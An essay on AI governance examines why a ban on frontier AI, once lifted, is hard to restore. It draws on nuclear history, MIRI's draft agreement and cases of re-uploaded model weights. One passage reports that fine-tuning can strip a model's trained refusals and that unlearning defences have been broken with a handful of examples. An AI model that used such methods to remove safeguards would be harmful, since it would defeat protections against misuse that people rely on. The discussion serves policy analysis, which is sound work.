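# Why Lifting a Technology Ban Is Hard to Undo Once Knowledge and Capability Spread

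## What it means to lift a ban and be unable to restore it

A technology ban forbids people from developing, holding or using a technology. States have banned or tightly restricted nuclear materials, certain pathogens, classes of firearm and many drugs, and researchers and public figures now propose bans on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A state can usually lift a ban it has imposed, but restoring the ban is harder, because in the meantime people copy designs, learn skills, buy equipment and build businesses, and they keep most of this after the ban returns.

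In a hypothetical case, a state forbids companies to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. It then exempts models for biological research, and companies train a dozen. Two years later, government testers find that these models can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The state forbids the training again, in the same words.

The new order changes a good deal. No company in the country may lawfully start such a training run, and companies in the middle of one have to stop. Inspectors can fine those that carry on, and investors will probably move their money elsewhere. But several things are just as they were the day before:

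- The finished models still exist. A trained model consists of its weights, a large set of numbers, and whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. If even one company published its weights, strangers in many countries have them.
- The methods are in papers and code that anyone can read.
- A few hundred engineers know how to do the work, and some of them live abroad.
- The chips are still in their racks.
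- Drug companies and hospitals that came to rely on the models have a reason to fight the order.

The testers found the danger in existing models, but the order only forbids making more of them. To regain its old protection, the state needs a wider ban than the one it lifted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to delay a pause. It is a draft agreement between states, with commentary, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Governments can concentrate on training if they act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, but after that they must also control inference, the running of finished models,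 which takes more invasive measures. The drafters concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights have already been released, though states could still prevent large modifications.

### Withdrawing a permission and withdrawing its effects

A *relaxation* is any step that permits something a ban forbade, from a limited licence for one laboratory to full repeal. A *second ban* is one that a state reimposes after a relaxation. Second bans are weak because of *diffusion*, the spread of designs, weights, skills and equipment to people whom the enforcer does not control. A relaxation is *recallable* if the state can reverse its effects as well as withdraw the legal permission.

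That last definition depends on the difference between legal and practical reversibility. A relaxation is legally reversible if a legislature or regulator can enact the old rule again. It is practically reversible if doing so would return the world to something close to its former state. In the invented case, the relaxation was fully reversible in law but not very reversible in practice. Other relaxations are hard to reverse in law but easy to reverse in practice. Suppose a state grants a ten-year licence for work in a single guarded building and cannot cancel it without a long court fight. Once the state wins, it locks the building and the activity more or less ends.

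How far lifting a ban can be reversed in practice depends on how people used the permission. If every company in the example had kept its model weights on its own computers and sold access over the internet, an order to switch the models off would have reached nearly all the copies. The engineers would still have known how to build the models, but rebuilding one takes time and chips, and inspectors can watch for signs of both.

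A restored limit may also be weaker than the original. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, if a state restores a computing ceiling at its old number two years after first setting it, the ceiling will allow models that would originally have needed nine times as much computing. Lifting the ban may not have caused all of this weakening, since the ceiling would have lost some of its force anyway if research had continued elsewhere.

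### Why the two choices are unequal

At the end of two years, a state that kept its ban can normally still lift it, but a state that lifted its ban may be able to restore only the wording and not the effect. A state that keeps a ban too long loses the benefits the technology would have brought in the meantime, which can be large, but it can correct the mistake as soon as it notices. Lifting a ban too early can be a permanent mistake. Scher and colleagues rely on this difference when they argue for a halt that could last decades, since leaders who plan for a long halt can shorten it if they later decide that less time is enough.

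This is a default, and it has exceptions in both directions.

A ban can become harder to lift safely while it is in force. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay on pausing AI, describes how an ineffective pause could leave the world worse off than no pause. Governments may use up their political will on it, and the leading developers may lose their lead over less careful ones. Computing hardware may also accumulate during the pause, making development faster and more dangerous when it resumes than it would have been before. According to the essay, a simple, naive slowdown is still probably better than nothing.

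A ban can also fail because of what others do. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Those leaders would still have a choice, but their options would be worse than the ones they started with.

Some relaxations are easier to reverse, at least at first. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified organism might escape and spread. Researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the risk, then resumed work under tighter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control was strong in such cases because public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to the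 money, and because the scientists formed a small, closely connected group. While the work stayed inside those laboratories, the agencies could probably have stopped it again. According to the article, the experts knew so little about the risk that the decision to proceed may have been a gamble that happened to succeed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it to avoid them. Collingridge claims that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, society can still steer a technology but does not know enough to justify doing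 so. By the time the harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but cars had become hard to change because other technologies had adapted to them and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also describe the obstacles he saw in people and organisations. Competitors work on improving the established design instead of exploring alternatives, and experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism.

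Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, and advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. In the book, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling also report the term *control cost*, the cost of applying the remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. When nobody knows that cost in advance, Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off.

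A ban holds a technology at the early end of Collingridge's sequence, when it is easy to control but people have little experience with it. Relaxing the ban lets people use the technology, which produces the missing knowledge but also entrenches the technology. In the invented case, two years of permitted use showed that the models were dangerous, but by then the state had lost much of its power to act on that finding. Had the testers reached the same result on one model in one locked building, the state would have lost far less of that power.

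Croy mainly objects that correctability costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor it. Croy argues that if prediction is impossible, the advice to take the most correctable path is useless in any particular case, since the mistakes to come might be trivial. Croy therefore drops the claim of total ignorance. The effects of most technologies are partly predictable, and where people can predict a danger with some reliability, that danger justifies spending money on correctability.

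This objection seems weaker against bans than against new technologies in general, because legislators usually ban something with a particular harm in mind. They therefore have at least a rough idea of how bad the harm would be if relaxing the ban turned out to be a mistake, but they tend not to know how likely it is.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the dilemma as real but often less severe in practice. Regulators began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. Nuclear power and civil aviation stayed fairly safe although nobody fully understood how such complex systems might fail, because the risk was confined to a limited number of facilities or to highly standardised designs, and competent organisations built in several layers of protection. The article adds that catching up late works only if the natural environment can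 withstand the damage in the meantime without collapsing. It also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that are hardest to manage, because the name covers many different activities whose risks depend heavily on how people use them.

The late controls that succeeded also applied to objects that regulators could find and that would eventually have needed replacing anyway. An old car wears out and its owner cannot copy it, and a reactor stays where it was built. A second ban on model weights would have neither advantage, because people can copy and move the file, and it does not wear out.

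### The question in current proposals

Several groups have proposed bans on superintelligence together with conditions for ending them. The best known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its single sentence, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that nobody should lift until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the step. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The organisers' own polling, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*,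 found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. The statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but includes no provision for restoring it if the consensus turns out to be wrong.

MIRI's draft agreement, published the following month, goes into far more detail. A coalition under the United States and China would cap the computing power that goes into AI training and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the exact conditions for lifting them open to debate, but suggest four:

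- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) with a years-long record of solving problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements of their own, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

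Some critics, who tend to favour a supervised build-up of AI over a halt, object that MIRI's draft has no exit plan. The best-developed proposal for such a build-up is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July 2026 as a call to slow everything down so that the world is ready. Part of the critics' complaint is that MIRI's draft would slow the practical safety research that could one day justify lifting the restrictions. Defenders reply that the draft sets up a governing body that can change the rules. They argue that this body can judge safety cases, meaning structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe, once developers can produce credible ones, and that it will know more by then than anyone writing a plan today. The critics answer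 that a body that starts approving AI development has in effect adopted their plan.

The text supports the defenders on procedure. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, that can amend the agreement by consensus, and a review conference every three years. Beneath the Council, a technical body can adjust the training limits, subject to a veto by any Council member. It can also authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology, even above the normal limit, and these would already be small relaxations. The power to amend does not answer the separate complaint about where the safety evidence will come from.

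The same procedure would govern a second ban. Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits, but it protects whatever limit is in force. Suppose the two governments agree to raise the training limit, and two years later Washington wants the old one back but Beijing does not. The head of the technical body can lower the limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but only for thirty days. After that, one veto is enough to restore the higher limit. Under this draft, a relaxation could therefore be hard to reverse legally as well as practically.

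In addition to setting what states are permitted to do, the agreement limits the capability of those that leave. A departing state must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. Inspectors can count chips and watch their owners destroy them, but they have no comparable way to collect model weights and methods that have already left the country.

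## What spreads: designs, weights, skills, equipment and interests

Inspectors can collect chips more easily than weights because a technology's capability sits in several kinds of thing, and each kind spreads differently. Five of them matter after a relaxation: written designs and algorithms; model weights; *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people learn by practice and from one another, and that written instructions do not fully carry; equipment and materials; and the firms and users that come to depend on the technology. They differ in what a copy costs, whether they decay, and whether an enforcer can trace or seize them:

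| Carrier | Cost of a copy | Does it decay? | Can an enforcer trace it? | Can an enforcer seize it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written designs and algorithms | Almost nothing | Not once many people have stored them | Rarely | No |
| Model weights | A download and some storage, though running a large model costs much more | The file does not, but newer models overtake it | Public copies, yes; private copies, hardly | Only from platforms and holders it knows about |
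| Tacit knowledge | Years of work beside experienced people | Yes, over a generation or two without practice | Partly, because specialists are few | No, but it can offer the holders other work |
| Equipment and materials | Close to full price for every unit | Machines wear out; some materials last for millennia | Usually, if they are specialised | Yes |
| Dependent firms and users | Nothing extra, since dependence grows with use | Slowly, as substitutes arrive | Yes, most of them are open about it | No; it has to persuade, compensate or outlast them |

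### Written designs and algorithms

Governments have tried harder to keep nuclear weapon designs secret than any others, but much of the information came out anyway, as the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the atomic bomb project, partly to avoid lurid speculation. In 1979 the Department of Energy sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing one writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit failed and in effect confirmed some of the conjectures. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed report on hydrogen bomb design in the public stacks of the library at Los Alamos, the original US weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake.

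AI methods would be even harder to withdraw, because researchers have published many of them openly from the start and legal controls often exempt published material.

Some of the most useful information, such as the fact that a weapon can be built, spreads without any document. Before August 1945 the Soviet government supported only a modest research effort on an atomic bomb. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, and this, together with fear of the West, made the effort a top priority. Britain's first test in 1952 had a similar effect in France, where many people had assumed that only a superpower could build such a weapon. The Smyth Report also disclosed that the Americans had produced two bomb materials, plutonium and uranium-235, so Soviet planners could concentrate on plutonium at first and avoid the expense of pursuing both equally fast. Relaxing a ban can reveal this kind of knowledge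 even if every design stays secret, because once a licensed company has shown that a method works, its foreign competitors know it is worth paying for.

It is less clear how much a design alone helps someone build a bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes three outsiders who worked part-time for three years and submitted a bomb design in 1967. A weapons designer at Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", but nobody built it. Pakistan had a better starting point, if US officials are right that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master implosion, the technique of squeezing the bomb's core with a precisely shaped explosion.

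### Model weights

Weights are more dangerous to release than a design because they are the finished product, and a copy performs exactly as the original does.

Copies of a model's weights are also cheap to store. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 8x22B, a language model with 141 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit*, a page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, offers a compressed version in fifteen files of about 5 gigabytes each, which would all fit on a cheap portable drive.

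Deleting a model from its developer's page only stops new downloads from that page. Every earlier download is a complete copy on a computer the developer does not control. It runs without any contact with the developer, and its holder can upload it elsewhere. Deletion therefore withdraws the model only if nobody downloaded it or everyone who did cooperates.

Microsoft took WizardLM-2 down on the day of release because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. In July 2026, more than two years later, one re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still public and showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Microsoft had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable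 copyright permission, so the people who re-uploaded it probably broke no rule.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, was much more popular, and the harm was much worse. Its developers had trained it on an index of internet pictures that included links to child sexual abuse material, and people used it to make more. The New York company Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a planned deprecation of models that nobody was maintaining, but the removal came days after a researcher asked the company why the model was still public.

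IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that Stable Diffusion v1.5 was downloaded over 6 million times in the month before its removal from Hugging Face. It also found the model still available on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of derivatives. A volunteer group uploaded a mirror to Hugging Face and last updated it nine days after the removal. In November 2025 that mirror, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads. The site's counters normally cover the last thirty days, so use of this one mirror may have been over a third of the old level. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so neither number is a count of people. Another re-upload, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was still online in July 2026. Its page describes the model as several generations out of date, but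 the model can still produce what it could in 2022.

Announcing a removal in advance may help the material spread. In 2025, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, but gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their work. Users spent that time organising an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

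None of these cases tested a legal ban on possessing the files. Microsoft and Runway withdrew their own copies, and no government searched for other copies. A government that ordered the large platforms to remove every copy could probably make a model much harder for casual users to find, but the order would have less effect on people who had already saved a copy.

Some developers that publish model weights accept that release cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out safety practices for the most capable open-weight models. It comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. The framework describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. If a developer later finds that a released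 model poses an unacceptable risk, the framework provides no way to recall it. It says only that mitigation must shift to the wider ecosystem, mainly hosting platforms and the firms that build on the model.

Monitoring is also difficult because, according to Tse and colleagues, developers have no central point from which to see how people use, change or pass on a model after downloading it. Developers can watch public derivatives, or guess at other misuse from how people abuse similar hosted models. They can also hide a fingerprint in the weights that lets investigators identify even modified copies. A determined user can defeat these fingerprints, but they make anonymous misuse harder. Licence terms help less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

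Developers also cannot rely on safeguards inside a model as a substitute for recalling it. Tse and colleagues report that users can often remove a model's trained refusals with a little further training, called fine-tuning. Researchers have also broken the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, in some cases by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Once one skilled team has removed the safeguards, it can publish the modified model for everyone else. A stronger defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing information when running the model. Developers must also exclude the material before training, so this defence does not help a state that discovers the danger two years after lifting a ban.

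### Skill that nobody has written down

The best-known argument that a technology can be lost concerns the atomic bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish knowledge that people can put into words from knowledge that exists only in practised people. Unlike a textbook, which can survive fifty years unread, a craft is lost if nobody practises it. If designing a nuclear weapon depends on a craft, and if all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the craft would die with its last practitioners. People could then uninvent the bomb in the qualified sense that later builders would still have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of what the diagrams leave out.

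The first builders of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for about forty people. Within three years it had a technical staff of around 3,000, and most of the trouble had come from engineering problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, shaping plutonium, and firing dozens of detonators at almost the same instant.

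MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the US weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs left out major pieces of physics and that only experience taught a person when to trust the output. They considered a prediction pretty good if the test explosion came within 25% of the predicted yield. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the whole country in the late 1980s ranged from fifty to seventy.

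Then there is the record of countries that tried to copy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists set out to duplicate it, with Stalin's full backing, and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos and took five years. Even Livermore struggled. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had on paper, but relations between the laboratories were poor and few of the newcomers had designed a weapon before. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were fizzles, the first so weak that it left the tower holding the bomb standing. (Livermore had also chosen an untried design, so inexperience was not the only cause.)

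The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi list most of the good reasons to discount some of this evidence. The designers were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, so it suited them to say that testing and experience were irreplaceable. But the minority who supported a ban said the same about tacit knowledge, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists. The copying times are also hard to interpret, because nearly every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work also teach some of the same skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule out that a group content with a crude weapon might manage with much less skill.

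The claim that lost skill would delay rebuilding seems well supported. A slower, larger effort would also give inspectors more to notice. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that US intelligence could follow even South Africa's small covert programme in reasonable detail. Skill also fades without anyone intending it. The United States stopped testing in the early 1990s, and in 2005 the head of its nuclear weapons agency told Slate, in *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would all fit in one bus. The loss of skill would therefore strengthen a second ban over time, provided that the ban stops people from practising.

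Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that skill and organisation decided which biological weapons programmes succeeded, even though the materials are cheap and some of them reproduce. Soviet military laboratories had already developed an anthrax weapon, but the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could not produce it from written procedures alone. Specialists had to come from the older sites to help, and the work took years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but failed to make an effective weapon from either anthrax or botulinum toxin.

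Ouagrham-Gormley finds that covert programmes divide their staff into separate teams to protect the secret, which also stops people from learning from one another. A restored ban can therefore slow work that continues in secret, even if inspectors never find it.

### How far this carries over to AI

The argument hardly applies to running a finished model. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about skill that people cannot pass on through documents or computer files alone. A model's developers could not put what it has learned into words, but a user can copy all of it in an afternoon by copying the weights. The page for the re-uploaded WizardLM-2 includes ready-made commands for installing the software and starting the model, so running it takes very little training compared with the ten years of apprenticeship in weapons design.

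The remaining barrier is hardware. Running that compressed model at a reasonable speed requires loading about 80 gigabytes into memory, more than most home computers can hold, and the largest models need several times more. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes computing power and expertise. This barrier is weaker than it sounds because one well-equipped group can run a model and sell access to people who lack the machines and the skill.

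The older argument applies better to training new models. Few engineers know how to run a very large training job, and a long enough halt would leave them out of practice. But this work is done on computers, and AI systems can do much of it themselves. If people keep capable models after a second ban, those models can help them relearn the lost skills, whereas retired bomb designers left behind nothing comparable.

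The most direct measurements of whether AI can replace hands-on skill come from laboratory biology, and the results so far depend on what researchers measure. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) consists of questions about practical problems in virus experiments, the sort that specialists learn to solve at the bench. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions from their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

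In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, rather than just answer questions about it. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and had them attempt tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, which is no real difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a range from somewhat reducing it to more than doubling it.

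The trial suggests that much of the skill barrier remained for beginners in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about people with some training, who may get more out of good advice, and the models it used are now more than a year old. A state that lifts a ban and relies on other people's lack of skill for protection should probably assume that this protection is shrinking.

### Equipment and materials

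Physical things are the easiest to take back, because nobody can copy them as easily as a file. Building the reactors that made the first American plutonium employed 45,000 people at its peak. A project of that size is hard to hide, and a state can shut down the reactors it produces. MacKenzie and Spinardi call control over bomb materials the key component of the existing system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

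Iraq's nuclear weapons programme shows both the strength and the limits of controlling equipment. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and other machines from companies in at least seven industrial countries. Foreign authorities intercepted some of the orders, especially electronics for detonators, but many got through because the same machines have ordinary industrial uses. In 1981 an Israeli air raid disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply the plutonium. By the Gulf War in 1991 Iraq still had no bomb. Inspectors who examined the programme afterwards found that its great weakness was a lack of skilled people. Equipment controls had delayed the programme, and the shortage of skills kept Iraq from finishing a bomb during the delay.

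Equipment gets harder to control as it becomes more common. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those in the US weapons laboratories of the early 1970s, while buying specialised metalworking machines still attracted attention. The same may happen with AI chips. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a data centre with tens of thousands of them, but a single server, which is enough to run many existing models, looks like any other.

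Equipment and materials also differ in how long they last. Chips fail or become uneconomic after some years, so the stock shrinks once a state cuts off new supplies. Early atomic bombs needed polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in under five months. But half of any plutonium-239 will remain after 24,000 years, so a state that reimposes a ban can't rely on decay to remove what the ban misses.

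### Firms and users that depend on the technology

People who rely on a technology have reasons to keep it legal, and their resistance can defeat a withdrawal that is technically simple. For example, OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so it could switch the model off for its customers at any time. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period. Users protested immediately. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had come to treat it as a friend and described feeling something like grief. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and the company did.

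OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that figure probably understates the attachment, since people on the free plan could no longer select it. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. Most people had found a substitute after six months with newer models, and the company could wait out the protests because it still held the only copies of the weights. If the weights had been public, the protesters could have moved to another host.

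A company can reverse such a decision in a day, and its stakes here were mostly commercial. A government that restores a ban has to contend with firms that have investors, employees and lawyers. Dependence on open models also grows quickly. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Many are surely trivial, but some are businesses, and not all of those will have a substitute ready.

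MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that uninventing the bomb would require a loss of tacit knowledge, control over materials, and a change in what the people and states that want the weapon are pursuing, which sociologists call the translation of interests. In their view, policy has concentrated on materials, perhaps because they are tangible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly holds that disarmament becomes hard to reverse when a state removes the hardware, lets the skills erode, dismantles the institutions around its weapons, and changes what the weapons mean to people. A weapons laboratory whose staff have moved to other work has less reason to campaign for its old mission. Likewise, a drug company would have less reason to campaign for its banned model if it had found another way to do the same work.

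## How long a second ban stays enforceable, and what it can reach

A state that lifts a ban has only so long to change its mind. The *recall window* is the time after a relaxation during which a second ban would still work. Counting from the day the relaxation takes effect, a state can use the window only if this holds:

> time to detect the danger + time to decide + time to enforce < time until the capability passes beyond the enforcer's reach

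A second ban can't reach a capability that people outside the state's control already hold, as they do with downloaded weights, or could build before anyone stopped them. The second case depends on *breakout time*, the time an actor needs to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to break a ban. Suppose inspectors take six months to notice a secret project and shut it down. The ban then works against an actor that needs two years to break out, but not against one that needs four months. Relaxing a ban shortens breakout times because more people then own the equipment and know the methods. Once a dangerous actor could break out faster than inspectors can respond, a second ban is no longer enforceable, even if nobody has started a secret project yet.

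MIRI's draft agreement allows existing AI chips to keep running for permitted uses, so a country that withdrew could start on superintelligence quickly. If states instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that the same country might need a decade or more. They chose the more permissive version so that existing models could still be used, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would compensate for the fairly short breakout time.

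### Noticing the danger and deciding what to do

Nobody has measured the left side of the inequality for a dangerous AI capability, but some partial figures exist. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 AI models on a single capability scale and tested how soon they could detect a sudden speed-up in progress with it. When they doubled the pace of progress in simulated data, their method usually detected the speed-up within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, so a government would want other evidence before acting.

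That method uses existing scores and is only meant to detect faster progress in general. It takes longer to find out whether a model helps people do a specific dangerous task. For example, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices tested models from mid-2025, and the results came out in 2026.

Decisions can take longer still. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that US officials had considered four restrictions on Chinese models, mostly in 2025, and that colleagues worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. More than a year later there was no ban. This was an ordinary policy dispute with a lot of money on both sides, and a disaster would presumably speed up the decision. But a second ban imposed only after a disaster would be too late to achieve much of its purpose.

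### From closed models to open ones

If a dangerous capability first appears in a hosted model, one that stays on its developer's computers, the state has until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same. Several groups have measured this lag:

- On general capability, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at four months on average between January and May 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months.
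- On cyberattack skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for the best open model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai.
- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

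The difference between public and private test results suggests that public tests somewhat overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. A fair estimate is between three and ten months.

The largest open models still need a server, so a capability takes longer still to reach ordinary computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch adds that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

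These lags are short for a government. A state that needs three months to notice a danger, six to decide and one to enforce takes ten months in all, which equals the longest estimate for open models. The lags could grow, though. Open developers learn partly through distillation, which means training on answers collected from the stronger closed models they are chasing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes how Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts in October 2026 and added safeguards against them. If such safeguards work, open developers will have to do more of the work themselves.

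All these figures assume that the company with the dangerous model keeps its weights private. If a licensed company publishes them, the lag is zero.

### The falling cost of training

People can also train a dangerous model from scratch, and this takes less computing as methods and data improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed falls threefold each year, based on a 2024 estimate. Most newer estimates put the fall at a faster rate, but they vary widely.

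Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold each year. Their results ranged from no fall to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used to measure how much extra computing improves a model. When they looked only at the most efficient models at each date, their central estimate rose to ninefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher figure by tracking the least computing any model has needed so far to match a given level. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower estimate of 1.6-fold a year when the amount of training data and the size of the model stay fixed.

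Gundlach's figure covers only better algorithms, while MIRI's also includes better data and the extra training that developers add after the main run. Someone who wants to reproduce a known capability can use all of these, so MIRI's catch-up figure is probably more relevant to a second ban. But it depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels, so I would not rely on the exact number.

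AI developers can catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier and took about an eighth as much computing to train.

Suppose that on the day a state lifts its ban, a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches a lower level *C* after log(10^26 / *C*) / log(*r*) years. MIRI's draft contains two useful values for *C*. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission.

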